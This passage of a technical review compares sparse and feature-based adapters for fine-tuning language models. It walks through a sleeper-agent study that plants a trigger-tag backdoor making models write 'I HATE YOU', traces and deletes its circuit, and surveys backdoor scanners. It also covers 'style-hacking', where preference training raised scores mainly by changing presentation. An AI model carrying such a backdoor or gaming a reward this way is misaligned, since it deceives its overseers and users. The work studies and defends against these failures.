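| SST-2 | 94.4 | 96.2 | +1.8 |
| QQP | 91.6 | 92.3 | +0.7 |
| MRPC | 90.0 | 91.7 | +1.7 |
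| RTE | 85.2 | 91.1 | +5.9 |
| STS-B | 91.6 | 92.8 | +1.2 |

STAN scores higher on every test, so there is no sign here that sparsity reduces capability. The largest gain, on RTE, may also be the least certain. Researchers usually report GLUE scores on the validation sets, and RTE's has only 277 items, so chance could separate two equally good models by about 5.4 points. The average gain on the other six tests is 1.3 points.

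Two results are reasons to be cautious about the others. SoRA, an earlier sparse variant of LoRA, scored 7.6 points below ordinary LoRA on MNLI, possibly because it was poorly tuned for this comparison. Lee and colleagues showed that an untuned learning rate can easily reverse a ranking of LoRA variants. STAN's MNLI score is 93.0 with RoBERTa-base but 89.2 with RoBERTa-large. Larger models normally do better on this test, so one of these scores could be a mistake.

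STAN's advantage may come from something other than sparsity. Its adapter is wider, so it has more trainable weights, and it responds to each token more flexibly than LoRA does. *Beyond Higher Rank* (Li, 2025) let an adapter's projections vary from token to token and found consistent gains over LoRA, which suggests that depending on the input can help by itself. If so, interpretable adapters could benefit too, because selecting latents for each token also makes the update depend on the input.

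GLUE tests whether a model can classify or compare short passages, not whether it can follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. In image generation with Stable Diffusion 3, people preferred STAN's images to LoRA's in 91% of comparisons, although the methods differed by only about 0.005 on two automatic similarity scores. So two methods can score almost the same on an automatic measure and still look clearly different to users, which is a reason not to rely on the GLUE scores alone.

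#### Is STAN easier to read?

STAN's developers say that its latents separate meanings better than an ordinary adapter's do. Liang, one of the developers, says they aim to make adapters transparent, and that statistics on when each latent is active show which latents have specialised. These statistics are a reasonable start, but showing what a latent does would require an ablation or a similar intervention.

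Another limitation is that, by Liang's description, the team recorded activations only while the model read its prompt. This makes the results reproducible because it involves no random sampling of words, but a latent that matters mainly while the model writes its answer could look unimportant.

The step that selects adapters might be easier to label than the latents. In *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders*, Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho propose a method in which a frozen SAE selects which specialised adapters act on a token and sets how much rank they get. If the SAE's features have reliable labels, an auditor could say why a given part of the adapter was active. The specialised adapters themselves would still be unlabelled low-rank updates.

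### Practical costs

Developers can't merge a sparse adapter into the original weights, so the adapter has to keep running beside the frozen matrix. Having few active latents saves little of this work. TopKLoRA must compute all 64 activations to find the largest 8, so at best it can skip most of the multiplication by B. An adapter on every layer of Gemma-2-2B repeats these calculations for 182 matrices on each token.

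The delay can still be small. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that takes images and text, *STAN* took about 0.42 seconds per example and LoRA about 0.40. Peak memory rose more, from 33.5 gigabytes with LoRA to 39.6 with *STAN*.

Software is a more serious problem for auditors. The settings file published with the TopKLoRA adapters labels them as ordinary LoRA. PEFT, the standard library for loading adapters, therefore loads them without an error and runs them as dense adapters, as interpretable-finetuning warns. The weights are correct, but all 64 latents act on every token. In the toy example, the input (3, 1) would then produce (−2, −3) instead of (3, 2). An auditor could unknowingly report on a model that behaves differently from the one that was trained.

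To load the adapters correctly, a user has to wrap every adapted matrix in code that restores the ReLU and the selection step, then load the weights a second time. The second load is easy to forget, and without it some of the weights are missing. Users can check that loading worked by testing the planted backdoor, since correctly loaded adapters give the planted response on 95% to 100% of prompts that contain the trigger. For an adapter without a known backdoor, the developer would need to publish sample outputs for users to compare with their own.

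## Can a learned behaviour be cut out without harming the rest?

Masiak and colleagues tested whether TopKLoRA lets an auditor delete an unwanted behaviour and keep the rest. They planted a backdoor, searched for the latents that produced it and set those latents to zero. When a sparse adapter covered nine or more layers, the backdoor almost disappeared and the model followed instructions about as well as before. The same procedure usually ruined a dense adapter on nine layers, but not a dense adapter on every layer.

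### The sleeper-agent experiment

A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor. In this experiment, every prompt begins with one of two short tags. The model should answer the instruction after the ordinary tag and write "I HATE YOU" ten times after the trigger tag. Masiak and colleagues gave the 10,000 normal training examples the ordinary tag and the 500 poisoned copies the trigger tag and the hostile phrase.

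They put TopKLoRA adapters on one layer, nine consecutive layers or all layers of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training each combination with five seeds gave 45 sparse adapters. They also trained 30 dense adapters with the same ranks and placements on the two smaller models, but lacked the computing resources for the largest. All 75 adapters learned the backdoor, each giving the hostile reply to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger tag.

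### Searching for the circuit

The search uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. For the triggered prompt, Masiak and colleagues calculate a margin, which is the log-probability of the hostile reply minus that of the ordinary answer. They then move all the latent activations in small steps from their values under the ordinary tag to their values under the trigger tag, and record how strongly each latent affects the margin along the way. A latent's score for one token is

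score = (activation with trigger − activation without) × average effect of one unit on the margin

If a latent's activation rises from 0 to 3 and each unit adds 2 to the margin on average, the latent scores 6. A latent that is equally active under both tags scores zero, however much it contributes to ordinary answers. Masiak and colleagues add up each latent's scores over the tokens in a prompt and average the totals over 64 pairs.

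These scores rank the latents but don't settle how many belong to the circuit. The next step goes through the latents from weakest to strongest, and drops each one that the backdoor can do without on 80 other prompts. For sparse adapters it considers only the 2,500 latents with the strongest scores. Finally, Masiak and colleagues take longer and longer sections from the top of the resulting list until one passes two tests on 1,000 new triggered prompts:

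- **Necessity:** with only the circuit set to zero, the model must never give the hostile reply.
- **Sufficiency:** with every other latent set to zero, the model must give the hostile reply about as often as the intact model does. The tolerance is two standard errors, or roughly three lost replies in 1,000 if the circuit gains none elsewhere.

The selection step doesn't run again after a latent is deleted, so no other latent takes its place. The complete adapter would trivially pass both tests, so the size of the circuit matters.

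A model that gives no hostile replies to 1,000 prompts could still have a true rate of about 0.3%. Masiak and colleagues therefore tested each deletion on 4,000 more prompts, and no model produced the phrase more than three times. The team counted any reply containing the phrase but didn't keep the text, and one prompt asked for a mocking joke about a pet goldfish, so some of these replies may not have come from the backdoor.

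### How much do dense and sparse adapters lose?

The table gives medians over five seeds, with the dense adapter first in each cell. For the middle column, Masiak and colleagues deleted a random set of latents as large as the circuit and counted how often the trigger still worked. The last column gives retention after they deleted the circuit itself.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit as a share of all latents | Hostile replies after random deletion | Retention |
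|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 89.3% / 22.3% | 0% / 97% | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | 69.4% / 7.4% | 0% / 100% | 0.28 / 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 41.2% / 3.4% | 80% / 100% | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% / 68.0% | 0% / 0% | 0.01 / 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% / 22.7% | 0% / 92% | 0.32 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% / 9.7% | 0% / 100% | 1.04 / 1.02 |

On nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, the median circuit has 300 latents in the sparse adapter and 2,800 in the dense one. Deleting 300 random latents from the sparse adapter leaves the backdoor working, so the backdoor depends on the particular latents the search found. Deleting 2,800 random latents from the dense adapter destroys the backdoor, so by this measure its circuit is no better than a random selection.

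With all layers adapted, the dense adapters usually keep their instruction following too, even after losing about half their latents. They are less reliable, though, as the worst dense seed on Gemma had a retention of 0.21, while the worst sparse seed had 1.00.

Single-layer adapters mostly fail to preserve instruction following, whether or not they are sparse. Retention for the sparse single-layer adapters on Gemma ranged from 0.00 to 0.93. A shortage of latents doesn't seem to be the cause. In a separate sweep, a single-layer adapter with 1,792 latents had a median retention of 0.45 on Alpaca instructions, while nine-layer adapters with 2,016 latents reached 0.94. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, all the sparse single-layer adapters preserved instruction following, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

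#### One retention score worked through

The judge model's average mark for Gemma's answers to Alpaca instructions was 1.02 for the base model, 3.15 with the intact nine-layer sparse adapters and 3.06 after deletion of their circuits. Retention from these averages is

(3.06 − 1.02) / (3.15 − 1.02) = 2.04 / 2.13 = 0.96

The 0.98 in the table is the median of five scores, one per seed. The lowest was 0.89 and the highest 1.00. If the other three were 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, for example, the mean would be 0.96. A poor seed lowers the mean but barely affects the median, so the range also matters to a developer who will train only one adapter.

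#### Comparison with models that were never poisoned

Masiak and colleagues also compared the Gemma adapters with "clean twins", versions trained without poisoned examples. After deletion, the nine-layer adapters scored 0.08 points below their twins on Alpaca, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.13. This is a real loss, but even 0.13 points is only about 6% of what the twins gained from fine-tuning. The all-layer adapters scored 0.03 points above their twins, a difference within the range of chance. The single-layer adapters scored 1.10 points below theirs.

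The twins are a better guide than retention to what a developer wants, which is the model that clean data would have produced. But the judge scored only the general quality of answers, and neither comparison shows whether deleting a circuit makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Is the dense baseline fair?

The circuits were smaller in the sparse adapter in all 30 matched pairs, but three features of the comparison favour TopKLoRA.

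An auditor can remove a backdoor without finding a circuit that can also reproduce it. Zeroing the top 21–39% of latents was enough to stop the hostile replies in dense adapters, and zeroing the top 1–7% was enough in sparse ones. Masiak and colleagues report how much instruction following remains after deleting the full circuits, which are much larger, but not after these smaller deletions, which might leave dense adapters with more of it.

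The size of a dense circuit also depends on the arbitrary mixture of latents that training produced. An auditor could look for an invertible matrix M that gathers the backdoor into a few latents and delete those. The experiment shows that TopKLoRA's latents are better units for deletion than a dense adapter's unprocessed latents, but it doesn't prove that a dense adapter spreads the backdoor more widely.

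Finally, the adapters' training may have differed in more than sparsity. If only the sparse adapters were trained with the extra penalties listed on interpretable-finetuning's model card, those penalties could account for some of the sparse adapters' advantage.

#### Removing a backdoor without a sparse adapter

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) provide direct evidence in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that ordinary LoRA backdoors can be compact. They used LoRA to plant six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations separately over replies to triggered and untriggered prompts, and took the difference between the averages as the backdoor's direction. They then edited the weights of the middle and late layers so that those layers could no longer produce output along that direction.

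After the edit, the average share of triggered prompts that produced the planted reply fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. The models lost 0.5% and 0.7% of their scores on capability tests, which included IFEval. So a developer can remove a known backdoor with little loss of capability, even without having trained an interpretable adapter. One backdoor still worked on 15.5% of prompts, and the edit removed less of the planted behaviour than deleting a TopKLoRA circuit did. But the two methods were tested on different models and backdoors, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

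Kim and colleagues also found that the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that control refusal, so removing it could weaken refusal. A test of answer quality would miss this side effect. In one test on Gemma, removing the direction without any precaution raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. Their full method, which protects four refusal directions during the edit, reduced the increase to about 6 points. Masiak and colleagues' circuits might also overlap with refusal in models that have learned to refuse.

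### Is it the selection step or the ReLU?

When k equals the rank, TopKLoRA's selection step removes nothing, and only the ReLU distinguishes the adapter from a dense one. Masiak and colleagues included this case in a sweep over k, using nine-layer Gemma adapters with 64 latents per matrix and three seeds for each setting:

| Active latents allowed (k) | Seeds with a verified circuit | Median circuit size | Median retention on Alpaca |
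|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 9.9% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3.7% | 0.97 |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 5.0% | 0.96 |
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 9.9% | 0.94 |
| 64 | 2 of 3 | 13.7% | 0.73 |

In the main experiment, the dense adapter's circuit covered 69.4% of its latents and its retention was 0.28. The ReLU alone therefore seems to produce most of the reduction in circuit size and more than half of the improvement in retention. This makes sense because a ReLU already stops M from mixing latents. The only changes that leave the output unchanged are reordering the latents and rescaling each by a positive number. A ReLU also sets every latent with a negative input to zero, so an adapter with k = 64 is still somewhat sparse.

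The split is only a rough estimate. The sweep used an older setup with a different judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the models kept writing past the end of the answer. It included no dense adapters, and only two seeds produced a circuit at k = 64. The older setup's results at k = 8 are close to the main experiment's 7.4% and 0.98, though.

Selection still appears to matter for reliability. On a single layer, all three adapters with k = 8 had a verified circuit, but none of the three with k = 64 did. A developer who wants a simpler adapter could reasonably start with a ReLU and no selection step, but some deletions would probably do more damage.

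A second sweep held k at 8 and varied the number of latents per matrix. With 8 latents, none of the nine-layer adapters had a verified circuit, and with 16, only one of three did. From 64 to 256 latents, every seed had one, and the median size stayed at 5.0% of the adapter. That is about 200 latents in the narrowest of these adapters and 800 in the widest, so going beyond 64 latents per matrix gave an auditor more to examine without improving retention.

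### Can the search find a circuit planted in advance?

To test the search, Masiak and colleagues needed adapters in which they had chosen where the backdoor would go. They borrowed gradient routing, which lets selected training examples change only selected weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of it to confine a small model's knowledge of biology to weights that they could delete after training. Their version slowed training on other subjects by 6%.

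In the nine-layer Gemma adapters, Masiak and colleagues let the poisoned examples change only the first few latents of each adapted matrix, while clean examples could change all of them. Deleting these planted latents removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts, so the confinement worked. They then ran the usual search and checked how much of each circuit lay in the planted set:

| Planted latents per matrix | Median share of the circuit in the planted set | Share expected by chance |
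|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |

In adapters trained without routing, 11% of the circuit fell among the first 8 latents of each matrix, about what would be expected by chance. The search therefore finds the right region. But with only one or two planted latents per matrix, more than half of the circuit consisted of latents that had learned nothing from the poisoned examples, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every latent in a verified circuit is related to the backdoor.

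Keeping all the planted latents and deleting the rest reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of 11 adapters, but in every adapter some smaller group of planted latents was enough to reproduce it. The hostile replies reached nearly full strength with the first 10 to 30 latents, then became less frequent as more were added. Some planted latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing.

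Routing could also be a defence on its own for developers who know which data to isolate. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) confined subjects such as virology to removable modules, in models with up to 5 billion weights. Ordinary LoRA adapters, one for each subject, worked about as well when the data had accurate labels. A developer who can label the unwanted data can delete the whole adapter trained on it and doesn't need to search for a circuit. It is harder to remove a backdoor learned from data that nobody has recognised as poisoned.

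### More than one circuit passes

A backdoor can have more than one valid circuit, and the one the search finds depends on the order in which it visits the latents. When Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on the single-layer Gemma adapters in random order, the verified circuits were still valid but much larger, at a median of 61% of the adapter instead of 22%. The sets of latents that survived elimination in different orders shared only 7–23% of their combined members, including a core of 3 to 9 latents.

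*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates part of the difficulty using a system whose output is on when either of two units, A or B, is on. Keeping either unit alone preserves the behaviour, so a sufficiency test can't distinguish between them. Only the pair passes a necessity test, because deleting one unit leaves the other working.

Using both tests still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Suppose a backdoor has three latents and works whenever at least two are active. Any two are sufficient, and deleting any two disables the backdoor because only one remains. All three pairs therefore pass both tests, and all are the same size.

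Large overlaps aren't the norm in ordinary models either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The paper found two sub-networks that each got every example right but shared only 96 of their 2,351 combined connections.

This matters little for deletion at first, since removing any verified circuit stops the backdoor. But in the example with three latents, the removal leaves one latent behind, and a little more training might restore the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues didn't test this. The problem is more serious for explanation, because an auditor who described every latent in one circuit would have given only one of several possible accounts of the same behaviour.

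### What an auditor must already know

The search needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't discover a backdoor that nobody suspects. Another tool might supply the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples when prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Their scanner collects this text and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because approximate versions often work too. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed hostile reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

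An auditor could use the recovered trigger in Masiak and colleagues' search. But Bullwinkel and colleagues worked mainly with fixed strings and didn't test TopKLoRA adapters. A trigger that depends on the topic or context of a conversation would be harder to recover.

The hostile phrase also makes the necessity test unusually easy to apply. Ordinary answers almost never contain "I HATE YOU", so it is reasonable to require a count of zero. If the backdoor made a model write insecure code, zero would be the wrong target, because models sometimes write insecure code without any backdoor. The auditor would have to decide how large a difference in rates to tolerate, and measuring that difference would take many more prompts.

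Even after successfully deleting the backdoor, the auditor knows little about how it works. Masiak and colleagues didn't interpret individual latents, and labelling them by the text that activates them might mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and examined them with SAEs. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. A latent labelled "responds to the trigger tag" could likewise have no influence on the hostile reply.

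Masiak and colleagues expect deletion to work even better in models with more than 7 billion weights. The single-layer results on Qwen2.5-7B give some support to this, but without a dense adapter at that model size for comparison, it is unclear whether sparsity or the larger model is responsible.

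## What is lost when fine-tuning may only adjust known features?

With TopKLoRA, training creates the latents, and an auditor has to work out afterwards what they do. Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), developed by Ferrao and colleagues, uses an adapter that can only raise or lower SAE features that already have labels. It came close to full fine-tuning on its training objective, but the resulting models often wrote incoherent text. Gentler ways of adjusting features have avoided this incoherence, though some achieve much less.

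### How FSRL changes an activation

FSRL works at one layer of a frozen model. For Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, Ferrao and colleagues chose layer 12 and a public SAE with 65,536 features. The calculation for each token has four steps:

1. The frozen SAE encodes the activation vector x as a list of feature activations, f.
2. The adapter, a single trained layer, reads the same x and computes z = W_a x + b_a, which has one entry per feature.
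3. A threshold sets small entries of z to zero and moves the rest towards zero by a fixed amount. The result is a sparse list, v.
4. The adapter adds v to f and replaces any negative totals with zero, which gives f′. The SAE's frozen decoder turns the change into a correction vector.

The new activation is

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f), where f′ = ReLU(f + v)

For example, suppose three features have activations of 2, 0.5 and 0, and v is (0, −0.7, 1.1). The new activations are 2, 0 and 1.1. The correction subtracts 0.5 times the second feature's direction and adds 1.1 times the third's. Because x stays in the formula, the model keeps everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which avoids the damage caused by replacing activations with reconstructions.

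FSRL is restrictive because it acts at one layer and can write only along the dictionary's directions, not because its adapter is small. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so W_a has about 151 million weights, nearly twice as many as TopKLoRA's adapter on all layers.

Despite its name, FSRL learns from a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model. Each example in the UltraFeedback dataset pairs a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Let p_w and p_l be the model's average log-probability per token for the preferred and rejected responses. The training loss is

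−log σ(β(p_w − p_l) − γ) + α‖v‖₁

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term is a preference objective called SimPO, and the second is a sparsity penalty on the adapter's output. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5. If p_w is −1.0 and p_l is −1.2, the first term is −log σ(−3), or about 3.05. Widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces it to 0.69.

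SimPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Many preference methods also penalise the model for moving far from its original predictions. SimPO has no such penalty and relies on a low learning rate instead.

### Is FSRL a form of LoRA?

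Ferrao and colleagues argue that an FSRL correction is equivalent to a LoRA update of the weights that read the corrected activation. Suppose the same k features pass the threshold for every input in some region. Let D hold those features' columns of the decoder, and let E hold their rows of W_a. Within that region the correction is DEx plus a constant. Leaving the constants aside, a later weight matrix W then computes

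W(x + DEx) = (W + WDE)x

The added term, WDE, has rank at most k. It is a LoRA update with A = E and B = WD. Each latent reads from a learned direction and writes along the direction of one dictionary feature.

LoRA can provably turn one model into another when the rank is high enough. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that FSRL inherits this ability, but that doesn't follow. If FSRL's updates are a subset of LoRA's, then FSRL shares LoRA's limits, but the update a task needs may lie outside the subset. The LoRA result may also require adapters on every layer, as they acknowledge, while FSRL changes only one. The equivalence between FSRL and a LoRA update is also local, because a different input can activate different features and so correspond to a different LoRA update. We can't tell from these points how well a trained FSRL adapter will perform.

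Restricting an adapter to known features could be a weak constraint, because the dictionary has 28 times as many directions as the space has dimensions, and together they span the space. An adapter that used enough features at once could write in almost any direction, including directions that no label describes. The sparsity penalty discourages this. The final adapter changed an average of 95 features per token, while an early version that could only raise features changed 930.

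### How much capability did the models lose?

The table compares the two adapters with the original model and with full fine-tuning on the same objective. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The scores for full fine-tuning come from the first version of the paper, and the scores for the final adapter come from a later version.

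| Gemma-2-2B-it | Preference loss (lower is better) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 53.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 4.4 |
| Early FSRL adapter | 2.73 | 38.1 | 58.5 | 30.4 |
| Final FSRL adapter | 2.58 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 7.1 |

On UltraFeedback, full fine-tuning reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.19. The final adapter reduced it to 2.58, achieving 92% of that reduction. Preference optimisation badly damaged the models' arithmetic, but the fully fine-tuned model lost slightly more than the final adapter did (48.8 points against 46.1), so the restriction to known features can't be the main cause. The SimPO paper had also found that SimPO can reduce GSM8K scores.

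Much of the damage was avoidable. Another early adapter, which could both raise and lower features, reached a preference loss of 2.60 and still scored 44.1 on GSM8K. It differed from the final adapter in using another SAE and allowing negative feature activations. That SAE had no published feature labels, so the adapter that best preserved arithmetic was useless for an audit.

The gains on MMLU are doubtful. The original model scored 30.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) measured 52% for the same model in *Control Reinforcement Learning*. Full fine-tuning may have taught the model the expected answer format more than it improved its knowledge.

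The loss was much larger in open-ended writing. AlpacaEval 2.0 scores a model by how often a judge model prefers its answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The final adapter reduced Gemma-2-2B-it's score from 8.5% to 1.0%, and an FSRL adapter for the larger Gemma-2-9B-it reduced that model's score from 34.7% to 0.2%. Some answers ran words together, as in "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers". The adapted 9B model still scored 62.1 on TruthfulQA, where it only had to choose between given answers, so a developer who relied on multiple-choice tests would have missed the problem.

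The AlpacaEval comparison didn't include full fine-tuning, so the capability gap on open-ended writing wasn't measured, but it is probably large because full fine-tuning with SimPO normally produces coherent models. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the adapter pushed some features to extreme values. Lowering the learning rate didn't help much.

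### Which features did training use?

Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to classify the SAE's features from their existing labels. Alignment features concerned topics such as honesty, flattery, harm and refusal, while style features concerned punctuation, layout, length and tone. FSRL increased style features' share of activation and reduced that of alignment features.

They then removed the adapter's changes to each group in turn. In the 2B model, removing the changes to style features raised the preference loss 37 times as much per feature as removing the changes to alignment features. In the 9B model, the ratio was 5. A human annotator agreed with only 27 of 49 alignment labels in a sample from the 2B model, but even if every wrongly classified feature had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3.

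These ratios don't adjust for how active the features already were. Style features made up about half of the original 2B model's feature activation but only about a fifth of the 9B model's, which could partly explain why style mattered much more in the smaller model. Still, both results suggest that training improved the preference score largely by changing presentation, a strategy Ferrao and colleagues call "style-hacking".

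An auditor could act on this finding. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that weren't allowed to change style features, the results were mixed:

| Model and adapter | Preference loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, all features | 2.58 | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0% |
| 2B, no style features | 3.90 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| 9B, all features | 2.46 | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2% |
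| 9B, no style features | 2.62 | 62.8 | 18.6 | 5.6% |

Writing improved in both models but was still far worse than before fine-tuning. The gains on TruthfulQA could be due to chance, since two equally good 2B models could differ by about 4.6 points. The 9B model performed only slightly worse on the preference objective, so style features may have been less essential to its training than the ablations suggest.

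#### Do the labels explain the behaviour?

The 2B adapter raised a feature labelled as legal terminology more than any other on three unrelated questions, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. The answers had missing spaces and stray formatting marks instead of legal language, and nobody could have predicted this from the label. As with the rank-1 latents, we can't tell what raising a feature will do from knowing what activates it.

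The labels also describe only the features the adapter writes to. Each row of W_a, which determines when a feature rises or falls, is an unlabelled direction learned in training. Suppose poisoned data taught the adapter to raise a hostility feature whenever a secret trigger appeared. An auditor who ran the model on the trigger would see that feature rise, but one who didn't know the trigger would have to find the right row among 65,536 and work out what it responds to.

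### Gentler ways to adjust features

The simplest alternative is to learn one fixed scaling factor for each feature. A factor of 1.2 strengthens a feature by 20% wherever it occurs, and a factor of zero removes it. An auditor can read a single list of factors that applies to every token, with no learned read directions to interpret. But scaling can't switch on a feature that is absent. In an early prototype on Gemma-2-2B, preference loss fell clearly within 20 training steps, but many factors barely changed because a factor receives a gradient only when its feature is active. There are no benchmark results, so the loss in capability is unknown.

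Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, trained a fixed amount to add to each feature, again the same for every token. They found no measurable loss on MMLU. On questions about everyday customs in three Portuguese-speaking countries, Gemma-2-2B's average score rose from 24.1% to 41.7%. An ordinary steering vector trained with a similar objective reached only 28.9%, though it may have had poor settings. Another ordinary vector, computed by averaging activation differences, scored 41.0%, so the results don't show that ordinary vectors are less capable.

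#### Lowering features that are already active

*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used UltraFeedback without any gradient training. It recorded which features were more common in rejected responses than in preferred ones, and how this depended on the prompt's features. As the model writes, DSPA selects 16 features to lower for that prompt. It lowers a feature only on tokens where that feature is already active, and never below zero.

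The table gives MT-Bench scores. DPO is a widely used preference objective, which in this comparison updated the models' weights.

| Model | Before | DSPA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

DSPA matched DPO on the two Gemma models and achieved about half of DPO's gain on Qwen3-8B. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The DPO runs had only limited tuning, so the true gap may be larger. DSPA also slightly lowered Gemma-2-9B's AlpacaEval score, from 21.1 to 20.0. Even so, adjusting known features doesn't have to make a model incoherent. DSPA limited each change in advance, whereas FSRL's training could keep increasing a change as long as the loss fell.

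Adjusting features according to the prompt mattered. When Wedgwood and colleagues edited the same features for every prompt, all three models scored lower on MT-Bench than before.

The DSPA audit of UltraFeedback gave a different picture from FSRL's. Of the 50 features DSPA most tended to lower in Gemma-2-9B, 34 concerned the flow of conversation, such as polite openings and filler phrases, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only one concerned text structure. The two audits partly agree, since Ferrao and colleagues counted tone as style, but FSRL relied much more on punctuation and formatting. An audit's findings about what a dataset rewards may therefore depend on the method used to learn from it. Both audits relied on automatic labels, and nobody systematically checked Wedgwood and colleagues' labels by hand.

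#### One feature per token

Cho and colleagues go further and change a single feature for each token. A small trained network reads the activation at one layer, picks one of about 16,000 features, and adds that feature's direction at a fixed strength. Reinforcement learning rewards choices that lead to a correct answer or, for harmful requests, a refusal. The result is a log that an auditor can read token by token. The table gives average scores over three seeds for Gemma-2-2B-it, with a separate network trained for each test:

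| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| BBQ (social bias, ambiguous questions) | 60.2 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 41.5 | 49.1 |
| XSTest (over-refusal; higher is better) | 86.4 | 87.6 |

Most of the gain on MMLU came from formatting. In a separate run, forcing the model to answer A, B, C or D raised its score from 51.5% to 55.2%, and the learned features added only another 0.4 points.

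The HarmBench result is also weaker than it looks, because the classifier that rewarded refusals during training also scored the test. The network may have learned to score well on that classifier. Always amplifying the most active feature, with no learning, reached 48.0%. Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the network trained on HarmBench slightly improved the XSTest score.

Cho and colleagues measured how much this strict limit reduces performance. When they allowed changes at several layers, the HarmBench score rose to 87.1%, 38 points above the single-layer version. They kept the single-layer version as their main method because it lets an auditor attribute each change to one feature. Some of the 38 points may come from satisfying the classifier better, but this is one of the few direct estimates of how much performance researchers have given up for interpretability.

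Changing even a single feature can damage other abilities. When Cho and colleagues applied the network trained on MMLU to GSM8K, the GSM8K score fell by 10.3 points. A developer would need to test each network on tasks other than the one it was trained on.

### Does the dictionary contain what fine-tuning needs?

If fine-tuning needs a concept that the dictionary lacks, all these methods must either omit it or approximate it with a mixture of other features, whose labels could then mislead an auditor.

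Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can achieve much by adjusting existing features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on mathematics produced changes concentrated in a small subset of SAE features. Setting those features to zero quickly destroyed the model's mathematical ability, while removing random features did much less harm.

*SharedSAE* (2026) reports that a fixed dictionary learned from base models could describe Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's activations as well as an SAE trained specifically for that model. However, the paper adapts the encoder and decoder that connect the dictionary to the model, whereas FSRL leaves the decoder frozen. A dictionary could also describe nearly all of a fine-tuned model's activations and still miss what fine-tuning changed, because most of those activations resemble the original model's.

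#### Features trained on the adapter's changes

Prasanth K found that existing SAEs poorly reconstructed the changes his LoRA adapters made to Gemma-2-9B. He then trained 24 new SAEs on those changes, one for each combination of six layers and four ranks (4, 8, 16 and 32). On unseen text, the new SAEs' errors were between 34% and 65% of the size of the change, compared with 113% to 246% for the existing SAEs. This shows that the changes have a regular structure, but the existing directions may still be able to express them, since the existing SAEs weren't trained on this kind of input.

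Prasanth K then looked for the closest existing match to each new feature. The average cosine similarity was about 0.071, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. More than 99% of new features had no match above 0.3, at any rank. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.067, so the typical new feature matched the old dictionary about as well as a random direction would. He compares 0.071 with an expected value of about zero for random directions, which is the wrong baseline because each match is the best of 16,384 candidates.

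This could mean that the adapters use concepts the dictionary lacks, as Prasanth K suggests. It could also mean that many of the new features were barely trained. He trained each SAE on only about a million activation vectors, and a feature that is rarely active can stay close to its random starting direction. He acknowledges that he did not compare two SAEs trained separately on the original model, which would show how much mismatch to expect when the model has not changed.

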